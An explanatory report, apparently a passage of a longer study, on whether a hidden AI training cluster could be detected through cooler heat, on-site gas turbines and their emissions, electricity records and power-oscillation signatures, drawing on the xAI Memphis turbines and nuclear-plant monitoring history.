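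An analyst cannot reliably scale up from the 2%, because the temperature of a cooler depends on how its operator runs it. If the operator doubles the airflow, the air warms only half as much while carrying away the same 10 MW, and the coolers drop to 7 or 8 K above their surroundings. An analyst who assumed a fixed airflow would conclude that the site had halved its power. The same problem applies to power stations that discharge warm water. The *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project*, an account of an American research satellite, explains that estimating a plant's output requires knowing the volume of the discharged water as well as its temperature.

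The size of the coolers can mislead an analyst even more. A chiller with 24 fans covers roughly 30 square metres if each fan is about a metre across. At the 1.65 MW per chiller that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, six chillers could serve a 10 MW site while covering only 180 square metres, and they would warm a 100-metre pixel by about 0.3 K. The reference cluster's 75 to 90 chillers would cover around 2,500 square metres, not much more than the coolers in the earlier 10 MW example, so two sites that differ fifteenfold in power could look almost the same in a thermal image.

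Temperature is a better guide to whether a site is working at all. A cooler that receives no heat from the computers stays close to air temperature whatever the airflow, though its motors add a little heat. Thermal images therefore complement fan counts, which give the most heat a site could shed but not whether it is shedding any. If half the chillers are cold, the site is probably running well below capacity. If all of them are warm, it may still be running well below capacity, because an operator may spread a small load over all the units.

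### Vineland: coolers in place but cold

A drone survey in New Jersey used temperature in this way to check whether a data centre was operating. The cloud company Nebius planned six units of 50 MW each at Vineland, and industry listings described the first as operational since October 2025. The data firm SynMax flew a thermal drone over the campus on 9 March 2026 (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, 2026). The first building looked finished, with cooling units across its roof, but those units were uniformly cold in the thermal images, and SynMax concluded that the building was not yet energised. The listings also described the second building as operational, but it was still a steel frame.

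SynMax sells such flights, and its report emphasizes how they correct the industry's optimism, but the result is hard to dismiss. A 50 MW building has to release its heat, and warm coolers would stand out more clearly on a cold March day. One flight can't show whether the building had never run or was just switched off that day, but it does show that the building was not running at 50 MW when the drone passed.

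An ordinary photograph would have suggested the opposite, as photographs of finished-looking halls at Abilene did. The Vineland method would also apply if a state secretly moved the chips out of an exposed site. The site's chillers would go cold unless the owner heated them some other way, and each megawatt of substitute heat would use a megawatt of power that the hidden site might need. The owner could get by with less heat than the chips had produced, though, by slowing the fans to keep the chillers warm.

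A drone gets close enough to show individual units, but a rival state would not allow one over its data centres without an agreement. From orbit, an analyst would need something like HotSat-1's resolution, several clear nights and a reason to look at that site. Stanford HAI estimates that a human analyst can review about 100 square kilometres of high-resolution imagery a day, while commercial satellites photograph millions. Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centres to be difficult to detect, which is one reason they would rather track chips than search for buildings.

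### Does a data centre warm the land for kilometres?

Data centres would be far easier to find if they warmed the land around them, because free, coarse images would then be enough. Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) report warming of this kind in *The data heat island effect*. They used NASA measurements of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid, and the locations of more than 11,000 data centres. To limit the influence of cities, they kept only sites outside dense urban areas, which left 6,733 after cleaning. For each site, they compared the temperature around the start of operations with the average of the five years before.

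The average rise was 2.07°C, and individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. The warming was about 1°C at 4.5 km and faded at around 10 km. Marinoni and colleagues count up to 343 million people within that distance. Fortune (2026) reported the figure and warned that other scientists had not yet reviewed the study. Marinoni and colleagues assume that the computers' heat is responsible, an assumption that Uptime Institute, a data centre advisory firm, also points out in a note.

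Waste heat is too small to explain the warming that the study finds. In a rebuttal on his blog, Masley takes a large data centre of 100 MW and supposes, unrealistically, that all of its heat goes into the ground within 1.6 km. That comes to 12.5 watts per square metre. An outdoor surface in a light breeze loses at least 10 watts per square metre for every degree it warms, so the ground would warm by at most 1.25°C, less than the 1.5°C that the study finds over that distance. Masley estimates that only 2 to 5% of the heat would reach the ground there, enough to warm it by a few hundredths of a degree. The argument is even stronger at the study's outer limit of 10 km, because all 150 MW of the reference cluster, spread over a circle of that radius, would come to half a watt per square metre.

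Masley attributes the warming to new buildings and tarmac, which on a sunny day can be 20°C warmer than the grass they replaced. A building and car park of 25,000 square metres would fill a tenth of a 500-metre pixel and raise its average by 2°C, even with every computer switched off. New roads, warehouses and power equipment nearby would explain the warming further out. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare the data centres with other new buildings, which would have tested this explanation directly.

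The temperature jumps in the month the data centres open, even though construction takes many months, and this remains unexplained. Masley first suggested that roofs and car parks are built last, but withdrew the point about roofs after readers with building experience objected. The opening dates in the database may actually mark the end of construction. Waste heat does not explain the jump well either, because operators install computers gradually and the heat should grow over months.

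The energy objection is convincing enough that an analyst shouldn't expect to see warm land around a hidden cluster. A 500-metre map would mostly flag new construction of any kind, including supermarkets. Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues (2025), in *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard*, object more generally to using land surface temperatures to judge the heat that people in cities face.

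### What nuclear inspectors could learn from hot roofs

Arms-control researchers have tried to use heat to monitor secretive states since well before the first large AI cluster. In the late 1990s, governments discussed a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and inspectors would have needed to know whether old plants had shut down. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, concluded that commercial satellite photographs with one-metre pixels would show the vapour above large cooling towers, and that Landsat's thermal images would show the hot roofs of the biggest enrichment plants and warm water flowing from reactors.

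Those plants used gaseous diffusion. Compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers, and molecules containing the lighter uranium atoms used in bombs pass through slightly more often. Each step enriches the uranium so little that a plant needs thousands of steps. The plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000, in three buildings of 10 to 13 hectares each. At full capacity it used 2,260 MW, and the compressors turned more than 90% of that into heat.

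Zhang expresses a thermal sensor's sensitivity as the area of one pixel multiplied by the smallest temperature difference the sensor can register. A source smaller than a pixel becomes detectable when its area multiplied by its temperature difference from its surroundings exceeds that threshold. The last column below applies this rule to coolers 15 K warmer than their surroundings.

| Sensor | Pixel | Threshold (m²·K) | Coolers needed at 15 K |
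|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat-5 | 120 m | 7,000 to 14,000 | 470 to 930 m² |
| Landsat-7 | 60 m | 2,000 to 4,000 | 130 to 270 m² |
| ASTER | 90 m | 1,600 | about 110 m² |

By this measure, the 10 MW site with 2,000 square metres of coolers has a signal of 30,000 m²·K, which even Landsat-5 should detect. The compact version with six chillers has a signal of 2,700 m²·K, which only ASTER would clearly detect. These limits reflect only the instruments. A real site needs a much stronger signal to stand out, because sunlit roofs, bare soil and tarmac differ from one another by many degrees.

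Some early tests on smaller plants failed. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, obtained two Landsat-5 images of a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven, near New York City, one from a day when it was running and one from a day when it was not. It found no convincing sign of heat in the first image. Zhang examined a 1989 image of China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which used up to 86 MW in a building about 600 metres long and 60 metres wide, and found no evident warmth on the roof. He could not tell whether the plant was idle or its narrow roof filled too little of each pixel.

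Intelligence agencies with better cameras have also misjudged such plants. American intelligence was badly wrong about when another Chinese diffusion plant began operating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. In 1972, it estimated that the plant was still under construction and would be in full operation by late 1974.

### Nine-tenths shut down and still warm

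Portsmouth is the closest thing to a test of whether an analyst would notice that a plant had been largely emptied. The plant stopped making weapons-grade uranium in 1992, and by 1994 its operators had shut down 85 to 90% of the stages in one of the three buildings. Bernstein compared Landsat-5 images from February 1991 and March 1994.

In 1991 the three roofs were within 0.7°C of one another and 11 to 12°C warmer than the landscape. In 1994 the roof of the mostly idle building was 4°C cooler than that of the busiest one. A shutdown would cool the roof, but errors in the supplier's image processing could account for 2°C of the difference, and wind had blurred the 1991 image. Bernstein declined to conclude that the method could detect the shutdown. The mostly idle building was still almost 18°C warmer than the landscape, partly because the sun was heating its roof.

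He did conclude that thermal images could show whether a whole diffusion plant was running. He recommended using them to prompt inspections and reduce how often inspectors had to visit, but not relying on them alone. A host country could also interfere, for example by changing a roof's emissivity or insulation, or by running other heat sources nearby. In a companion report on confirming that diffusion plants have shut down, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify…*, Zhang and von Hippel judge that satellites can settle whether a large plant is running "in the absence of significant concealment efforts".

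### Why centrifuge plants escape, and which kind an AI cluster resembles

Most countries have since replaced diffusion with centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it. Bernstein estimates that a centrifuge plant has about a tenth of the power use and roof area of a diffusion plant with the same output. It needs no cooling towers, and its roof would fill at most one Landsat-5 pixel. Zhang calculated that detecting such a plant would take 20-metre pixels and a sensitivity of 0.1 K. HotSat-1's pixels were much smaller than that, but its camera would also need that sensitivity.

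The temperature indoors matters too. The uranium gas in a diffusion plant would condense if it cooled, so the machinery halls have to stay at 60 to 80°C. Bernstein worked out how much of this reaches the roof by setting the heat that passes through it equal to the heat it loses to the air and sky:

5 × (T inside − T roof) = 10 × (T roof − T air) + radiation

Each side is in watts per square metre, and the 5 is for a roof ten centimetres thick that insulates fairly well. Solving the equation shows that the roof warms by about a quarter of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. With 60°C under the ceiling and 4°C outdoors, the roof is 14°C warmer than the outside air. An AI hall has to keep its computers cool, and if the air under its ceiling is at 30°C on a 20°C night, the same roof is only about 2.5°C warmer than the outside air. A heated shop in winter would warm its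 roof as much.

Like a diffusion plant, an AI cluster uses a lot of power, runs day and night, and must shed a lot of heat. The reference cluster draws 150 MW, nearly twice Lanzhou's peak. But pipes carry its heat out of the hall to coolers, whereas at Portsmouth the buildings themselves were hot, so an analyst looking for a large warm roof would probably miss the cluster. The coolers are a smaller target, and an operator can choose their size and temperature more freely than Portsmouth's managers could with their roofs.

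Better chips are reducing the power AI clusters need for a given amount of computing, as centrifuges did for uranium enrichment. With the best chips of 2028, a cluster as capable as the reference one would give off less heat than the Brookhaven reactor that Landsat-5 missed. If efficiency kept improving at the pace of Google's Omaha campus, the power needed for the same computing would fall tenfold in about five years, the same saving that Bernstein gives for the change from diffusion to centrifuges.

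## xAI in Memphis: can on-site generation be hidden?

A cluster that generates its own electricity needs no transmission line and does not appear in a utility's records. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has used gas turbines on trailers at both of its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The second, more than six times the size of the reference cluster, still depends on them. Officials and residents disagreed for months about how many turbines there were and how many were running, but outsiders eventually settled both questions. The case therefore gives some idea of whether on-site generation reveals a cluster.

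### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced xAI's first Memphis site on 5 June 2024 with few details about its power supply. Residents were the first to notice the on-site turbines, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which campaigned against them. In August the center asked the county health department for any turbine permits, and the department had none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025.

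On 9 April 2025 the group published photographs from a flight over the site, which showed 35 turbines. Turbines are easy to recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists study describes round exhaust stacks next to square air filters, in neat rows, all facing the same way. But an ordinary photograph can't show whether turbines are running, and within days the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were. The group then commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera. Its images of 24 April showed more than 30 running, and Gas Outlook reported 33 of 35.

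A running turbine is much easier to identify in a thermal image than a running chiller. The exhaust of a simple gas turbine leaves at around 500°C, and a surface that hot radiates about 20,000 watts per square metre, some fifty times as much as ground at 15°C. The mouth of one stack three metres across would radiate about 0.14 MW. All the coolers of a 10 MW data centre radiate only about 0.18 MW more than the ground they cover would.

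xAI's defenders did not dispute the count for long and turned to the law. In a webinar that Willison quotes on his blog, a speaker said that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. The health department also treated the turbines as exempt, but never explained which exemption applied, according to Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee. In June 2025 the group gave notice of a lawsuit, and xAI removed the turbines that its permit application did not cover. The county issued the permit for 15 on 2 July. The Federation of American Scientists study dates a permit offer to 2024, but both the timeline and Pallone's letter indicate that none of the 35 had a permit in April 2025. A satellite picture from that October showed 12 turbines.

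The public did not get a full count of the on-site generators until ten months after the site was announced, even though anyone in Memphis could request records or charter an aircraft.

### Across the state line

Documents in Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) showed that xAI was considering 40 to 90 turbines for its second data centre. Hardiman's *Chamber*, in the Daily Memphian, reported the business association's answer that xAI did not plan to use turbines there and was "demobilizing turbines in Shelby County". This was true, but in July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power station about 1.5 km from the data centre, in Southaven, Mississippi, and put the turbines there. In notes quoted by 404 Media, Epoch AI suggested that xAI may have crossed the state line to get faster approval.

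That same month Mississippi's regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permit, because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The first public sign of them came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. By then Epoch AI had judged from satellite pictures that the turbines were connected, and had used this and Musk's posts to estimate that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running.

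Court exhibits and an order by the state's environmental commission later filled in the numbers:

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 18 | not stated |
| 6 January 2026 | 27 | at least 495 MW |
| 9 May 2026 | 57 | not stated |
| June 2026 | 60 | 1,445 MW |
| August 2026 | 69 | 1,771 MW |

On 18 August 2025, xAI's consultant told the regulator that the company planned for 16. A regulator relying on the company's statements would have had outdated information within two weeks.

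In late January 2026 the newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone over Southaven, and its *A different set of rules* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were hot. Public records showed that 18 had operated at some point since November. If the 15 were of average size and at full output, they were producing about 275 MW, but they may have been producing less, because a hot stack shows that a turbine is on and not how much power it is producing.

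xAI did not respond to Floodlight. The Mississippi regulator repeated that portable turbines were exempt under state law, even though a federal rule published that month treated them as stationary sources that need permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency referred questions about permits to local authorities.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April (Earthjustice, *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*). In June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security, according to DiGangi (2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). On 30 October a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", though she accepted that the regulator had told xAI they were. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data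 center* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that such equipment is temporary. The company that leases out the turbines depreciates them over 25 years, and one of its contracts for another data centre can run for 18 years.

Nearly everything outsiders learned about the sites in Memphis and Southaven came through channels that a secretive state would close. Such a state would not publish permit records, let campaigners photograph a site from the air or allow a lawsuit to reveal the number of turbines. A rival would have to rely on satellites, informants and whatever it could learn about fuel.

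### How quickly turbines can arrive

The Southaven figures also matter for breakout time. xAI added 30 turbines there in the 46 days between 24 March and 9 May 2026. Judging by the site's capacity before and after, they could produce more than 800 MW, so enough turbines for the reference cluster arrived about every eight days. Getting them running took longer. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) found that emissions lagged behind installed capacity, which suggests that xAI was using only part of the fleet.

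A new grid connection can take years and needs large transformers with long delivery times. Generators of this size typically produce power at 11 to 14 kilovolts, which suits the cables inside a campus, so a site off the grid may not need those transformers. Power probably wouldn't be what delayed a hidden cluster if the state building it already owned a fleet of trailer turbines. According to Pallone, Musk recently paid about $1 billion for a company that owns one of the world's largest such fleets.

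### From 150 to 375 MW of heat

Generating electricity on the site greatly increases the heat that the site has to release. A power plant turns only part of its fuel's energy into electricity, and the fraction is its efficiency:

fuel power = electric power ÷ efficiency

At 40% efficiency, on-site turbines need 375 MW of gas to supply the reference cluster with 150 MW of electricity. The other 225 MW becomes waste heat, mostly in the exhaust, and the computers turn the 150 MW into heat as well. The site therefore releases 375 MW of heat, two and a half times what it would release on grid power. With a grid connection, the waste heat from generation is released at a power station that may be hundreds of kilometres away.

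The chillers don't handle any of the turbines' exhaust heat, so an analyst who counts fans would still estimate 150 MW. The turbines are an additional signature. They need about 350 cubic metres of air a second, only a thirtieth of what dry coolers would move, but the exhaust comes out at several hundred degrees, and a site inside a mountain would need a shaft or tunnel for it.

A cubic metre of natural gas yields about 36 megajoules, so 375 MW takes roughly 0.9 million cubic metres a day. A pipe 25 centimetres across could carry that much gas at a pressure of 50 bar and a speed of about 4 metres a second. Workers have to dig a trench for the pipe, which shows in satellite pictures while it is open and often leaves a visible strip afterwards. The pipe also needs a station above ground to reduce the pressure.

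The amount of gas would be harder to interpret. Many ammonia plants make about 1,000 tonnes a day and use a similar amount, so a rival with access to the gas company's records would see a large, steady customer but not what the gas was for. A more efficient power plant would stand out less because it would burn less gas. Turbines that use their exhaust to make steam for a second turbine can reach 60% efficiency, which would cut the fuel to 250 MW and the gas to 0.6 million cubic metres a day. Such plants take longer to build and need their own cooling equipment.

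### Nitrogen oxides from orbit

Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, and satellites can detect one of them, nitrogen dioxide, by the sunlight it absorbs. Gauld and colleagues used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that stays above North America and measures nitrogen dioxide every daylight hour, with pixels of 2 by 4.5 km.

A single pass was too noisy, so they worked with averages over two weeks. They discarded cloudy scenes and those with little wind, and rotated the rest so that the wind always blew in the same direction. The plume from the turbines then fell in the same place in every scene and stood out in the average. They subtracted a background measured before the turbines arrived and calculated the emissions from what remained:

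emission rate = nitrogen dioxide per metre of plume × wind speed × 1.38

The first term is the amount of gas on a line across the plume, and the factor of 1.38 accounts for nitric oxide that has not yet turned into nitrogen dioxide. They also tested the method on seven American power plants that measure emissions with instruments in their chimneys. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they corrected the Southaven figures by that factor.

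Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume in December 2025, at least some weeks after the turbines started running, and estimated emissions of 530 ± 220 kg an hour. After February the average was 870 ± 165 kg an hour, about 19 times the roughly 47 kg expected under Mississippi's permit for 41 permanent turbines. Those turbines would have catalytic filters, and Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect emissions that low.

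For the reference cluster, the result depends on which emission figure is right. Gauld and colleagues estimate that turbines without filters emit 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 140 kg an hour at 150 MW. They divided by installed capacity, so the true rate per kilowatt-hour would be higher if some turbines were idle. The NAACP estimated in its complaint that 495 MW of turbines could emit 1,700 tons a year. That is 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour, or about 53 kg an hour at 150 MW.

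Neither amount would show up in a two-week average, since the random error in one such estimate was 213 kg an hour. Averaging about six months of data might reduce the error to around 65 kg an hour, which would make 140 kg an hour just noticeable if analysts already had a clean earlier record of the site. Filters would make even that undetectable. According to Willison, they reduce nitrogen oxides in the exhaust from 9 parts per million to 2, which would leave the reference cluster emitting 10 to 30 kg an hour. An ordinary gas plant 1.5 km from xAI's turbines emits about 21 kg an hour, too little to affect the study's results.

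At this scale, an exhaust search would probably miss the cluster, though it could help confirm that a known gigawatt site was running. TEMPO also covers only North America. For other regions, Gauld and colleagues suggest using satellites in lower orbits, which pass about once a day and so would give analysts fewer images to average.

Another way to measure a power plant's output is to look for water vapour. *Climate TRACE*, a project that estimates emissions worldwide, trains software to do this with ordinary satellite pictures. According to *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025), the method works only for plants with cooling towers or wet scrubbers, about 4% of the total. Simple gas turbines have neither, so the method doesn't work on them.

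### Diesel and sunlight

The traces of other supplies differ more than their heat does. The figures below are for a steady 150 MW:

| Supply | Heat released at the site | What the site needs | Most exposed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 150 MW | A transmission line | Substation, utility records |
| Gas turbines, 40% efficient | 375 MW | 0.9 million m³ of gas a day | Pipeline, hot stacks |
| Diesel engines, 40% efficient | 375 MW | 900 m³ of fuel a day | About 30 tank lorries a day |
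| Reactor, 33% efficient | 455 MW | A few tonnes of fuel a year | Construction, warm water |
| Solar panels | 150 MW | About 10 km² of land | The panels and batteries |

Diesel is the worst choice for a long programme, because a lorry would have to arrive every 48 minutes, day and night. It might work for a short programme run on the site's backup generators. Four days at 150 MW, enough to repeat the training of GPT-4, would use 3,600 cubic metres of fuel, which a few large tanks could hold. Storing a year's supply, about 330,000 cubic metres, would take tanks on the scale of an oil terminal.

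Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, and they add little heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. But in a sunny region a solar farm yields only about 13 watts per square metre of land on average, after allowing for night, losses and the gaps between rows. The reference cluster would therefore need a farm of more than 10 square kilometres, which would fill over 100,000 pixels in the free Sentinel-2 images, and some 2 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. Nobody could hide a farm this size, though big solar farms are common enough that it might not attract attention. An analyst would have more reason to look closely if no power line carried its electricity away.

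### Naval reactors

A nuclear reactor has no exhaust and needs very little fuel. To supply 150 MW at 33% efficiency, it has to make about 455 MW of heat. The reactor site would release 305 MW of that heat and the computers the rest. Typical power-station fuel yields about 50 megawatt-days of heat per kilogram, so the reactor would use about 9 kg a day, or a little over 3 tonnes a year, and one delivery could last for years.

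Scher and Thiergart cite naval reactors as evidence that a state can hide sizeable power generation. Submarine reactors are a good example because they fit into a hull about ten metres wide, run for years without refuelling and release their heat into the sea. By public estimates, the reactor of a modern American attack submarine produces around 200 MW of heat, so two or three would match the 455 MW.

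In practice it would take more, because small reactors of this type convert heat to electricity less efficiently. Russia's floating power station at Pevek, with two reactors derived from icebreaker reactors, makes 70 MW of electricity from 300 MW of heat. At that efficiency the reference cluster would need about 640 MW of heat, and two such stations would still supply 10 MW too little electricity.

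The comparison is also weaker than it looks because a submarine hides by moving. Rival navies know roughly how many submarines exist because they can watch the shipyards, but they lose track of where each one is. A reactor that powers a data centre would stay in one place for years and warm the same stretch of water or air. Coarse thermal images have missed small reactors, as Landsat-5 missed the 60 MW one at Brookhaven, but 455 MW is more than seven times as much.

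Some states can build compact reactors in factories, away from where they would run, as they do for their navies. A power reactor on land usually takes years to build in plain view, with a large crane, a containment building and a cooling system. A state with a naval reactor programme could instead order a few extra units among those for its fleet. The states that can do this include the United States and China, the two that AI agreements are mostly about. But the extra reactors and their fuel would take years to make, so even these states would have to order them long before the breakout, and earlier than they would have to prepare if they planned to use trailer turbines.

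### When private power plants are ordinary

Analysts can no longer treat on-site gas turbines as a sign that someone is avoiding the grid in order to hide, because so many American data centre developers now plan to use them. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* reports that in the first half of 2026 developers were planning 189 GW of gas generation to power data centres directly, nearly twice as much as before. That would be enough for about 1,260 reference clusters, though many of these projects may never be built.

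This helps a state that disguises its cluster as a commercial data centre more than one that hides the data centre's existence. As private gas plants become typical of AI campuses, turbines beside a large windowless hall make it more likely that the hall is full of AI chips. The 189 GW figure also covers only the United States. In a country where data centres mostly use the grid, a site with its own power plant would more naturally be compared with factories that generate their own power, such as aluminium smelters and chemical works.

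An analyst with good thermal images could try to tell a data centre from those factories by how it releases heat. A chemical works usually uses the heat from its turbines to make steam, and a smelter releases its heat from long rows of furnaces. A data centre has hot stacks on one side and, on the other, coolers that give off as much heat as the turbines produce in electricity. This would work less well if the state put the turbines several kilometres away and buried the cable between them, because the two sites would then look like an ordinary small power station and a building with a lot of air conditioning.

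## Electricity records: telling AI training from a smelter

The reference cluster would use about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity a month. If that came from the public grid, it would appear in the utility's records, unlike the power that xAI's turbines generate on site. But many other customers use as much, so the cluster would be hard to identify from the amount alone.

### Large, flat and common

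According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an analyst looking for an AI training cluster would look for a high, continuous load that hardly changes over the day. Offices and shops, by contrast, use much more power by day than by night. But smelters, chemical plants, paper mills, chip factories and bitcoin mines also have a high, steady load, as do some large hospitals and universities, so a cluster could pass for one of them.

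Koopmanschap and Barten quote a 2023 estimate that there is a 70% chance that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. The estimate is probably too low, because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. The 137 American crypto mines have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, half as much as the 150 MW reference cluster. Neither figure includes factories. A search for loads near 150 MW would produce a much shorter list than a search for loads above 10 MW, but it would still include smelters and chemical works. Loads of about 100 kW can't be told apart by size from those of millions of ordinary businesses.

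Hourly electricity records could narrow the list a little. Demand at an ordinary cloud data centre rises and falls with its users' day, while a training cluster runs closer to full capacity. A smelter's load is steadier still, because the metal in its pots freezes if the power stays off for more than a few hours. A training cluster's load can drop sharply when a job crashes or finishes, so a year of hourly readings might show drops that a smelter's managers would not allow. Bitcoin miners also shut down at times, usually when electricity becomes expensive, so these drops would not distinguish a cluster from a mine.

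### A cluster inside a factory's load

A state might avoid adding a new load by running AI chips on power that an existing plant already uses. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a podcast interview that China has an aluminium plant that uses more than 5 GW. He doubted that outsiders could tell if it switched from making aluminium to running AI chips, because other plants could make up the lost metal. This was an offhand guess, made when no Chinese company was known to have a cluster of 100,000 chips, but a rough check is possible.

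Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 MWh, so a 150 MW smelter produces around 260 tonnes a day from 500 tonnes of alumina, the refined ore. If the smelter closes and the reference cluster takes over its supply, monthly electricity use stays the same. The power line and main substation are already there, so an analyst can't treat them as signs of new construction.

The heat changes much more. Nearly half of a smelter's electricity becomes chemical energy in the metal, which lorries carry away. The other 80 MW or so escapes as heat, mostly through roof vents. Computers turn all 150 MW into heat, so the site would release almost twice as much as before and need dozens of new chillers.

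| Trace | As a smelter | As a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 110 GWh a month | 110 GWh a month |
| Power line and main substation | In place | In place |
| Heat | About 80 MW, mostly through roofs | 150 MW, through coolers |
| Daily freight | 500 tonnes of alumina in, 260 tonnes of metal out | Very little |
| Power swings about once a second | Little or none | Present during training |

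An analyst could still miss the change in heat, since the smelter would give off about as much as the Lanzhou uranium plant, which did not stand out in a Landsat image. A sharper thermal camera would show the long roofs cooling and a block of coolers warming up. The change would be harder to detect at a chemical works, because it already has cooling towers.

The factory could also keep running and divert only part of its power to the cluster. An inspector with the utility's records and the plant's sales figures could then compare the electricity used with the metal sold. If a 500 MW smelter diverted 150 MW, it would seem to use 20 MWh per tonne instead of 14, well above what a modern smelter needs. Diverting the same amount from a 5 GW plant would raise the figure only to 14.4, which is within the normal range. Patel's suggestion is therefore most plausible for the largest plants, but there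 are few of them and a rival could photograph each one often.

### The cycle in the power supply

AI training differs most from a smelter in how its power changes within a second or two. To train a large model, thousands of chips each work on a share of the data, exchange their results and start again. Calculating takes more power than exchanging, so the cluster's power falls and rises about once a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this pattern using published measurements. In its model, the chips calculate for 55 to 80% of each cycle, power drops by about 30% while they exchange results, and the reference cluster's power swings by roughly 35 MW.

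Inference (running a finished model to answer requests) has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) likewise describes repeated drops in the power traces of training and irregular bursts in those of inference.

A power spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's variation lies at each frequency, makes the difference easier to see. A regular cycle produces a narrow spike, called a line, at its frequency, while irregular variation is spread across many frequencies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to find the line from training with a single meter on a whole facility's supply. In their data, inference caused more variation around 1 Hz (one cycle a second) than training did, but the training line stood out about ten times more sharply.

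A real training run does not keep perfect time. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link delays the whole cluster, and the frequency wanders over seconds to hours. A test that expects a fixed frequency then loses the line. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow it. The method cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and computes a spectrum for each. It then looks for the best path through the 36 spectra, choosing one frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each:

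score = average of (prominence of the chosen frequency − penalty for moving)

Prominence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the power at that frequency to the median power in the band. The penalty is 1 for every 1/16 Hz that the path moves from one piece to the next. A slowly drifting line keeps a high score because the path can follow it with little penalty. Random bursts of inference rarely line up this way. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 at which the method classifies a load as training.

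Kimpson and colleagues simulated electricity recordings because they had none from a real facility. In each recording, one large job took 90% of the computers' peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The large job was training in 200 recordings and inference in another 200. With the threshold set so that 1% of the inference recordings caused a false alarm, the method detected 96 to 100% of the training runs, depending on how much the frequency wandered. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the frequency was steady and 23% when it wandered moderately.

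An operator who knew about the meter could try to disturb or disguise the cycle, but in the simulations nearly every attempt either failed or increased the computing needed for training. The most successful attempt hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detection method still caught 87% of such runs, with the false-alarm rate set at one in a thousand. To estimate the extra computing, Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model with 30 million parameters. The schedules that hid training best needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. The reference cluster would then do the useful work of about 52,000 H100e at the low end of that range and 27,000 H100e at the high end. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger, and the increase for them could be quite different.

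The method detects a rhythm that other kinds of computing can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested classifiers that combined several measures of the signal. These wrongly labelled at least 97% of recordings as training when the load was a regular stream of inference requests, a non-AI program with a similar cycle, or the cycling of a chip's own power controller. The test is therefore better at distinguishing a cluster from a smelter than at proving that a declared inference site has broken an agreement.

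The method might also work on a cluster hidden behind a factory's meter. In simulations, it found every training run that made up a fifth of the computing load, the share the reference cluster would have of a 750 MW site. The rest of the simulated load was other AI work, though. A smelter would probably interfere less than that, but a steel mill with electric arc furnaces, whose power jumps erratically several times a second, could interfere much more.

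Billing meters commonly record a total every 15 minutes to an hour, which is too slow to tell AI training from a smelter. A utility would need a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over one second, a once-a-second cycle in power use cancelled out, and the detection rate fell to 32%.

### A probe on the chip's supply cable

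A probe close to a chip picks up much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put one around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200, a newer version of the H100. The probe detects changes in the current by measuring the magnetic field around the cable. They sampled it 10 million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 openly available AI models, each recorded during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip.

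Gargiulo and Kulp trained a program to sort the recordings into AI training, inference and non-AI computing. It was right 97% of the time on AI models that it had not encountered before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters, because memory speed limits this step. Most of the useful detail was below about 20 kHz, and accuracy barely fell when the researchers kept only one sample in 256.

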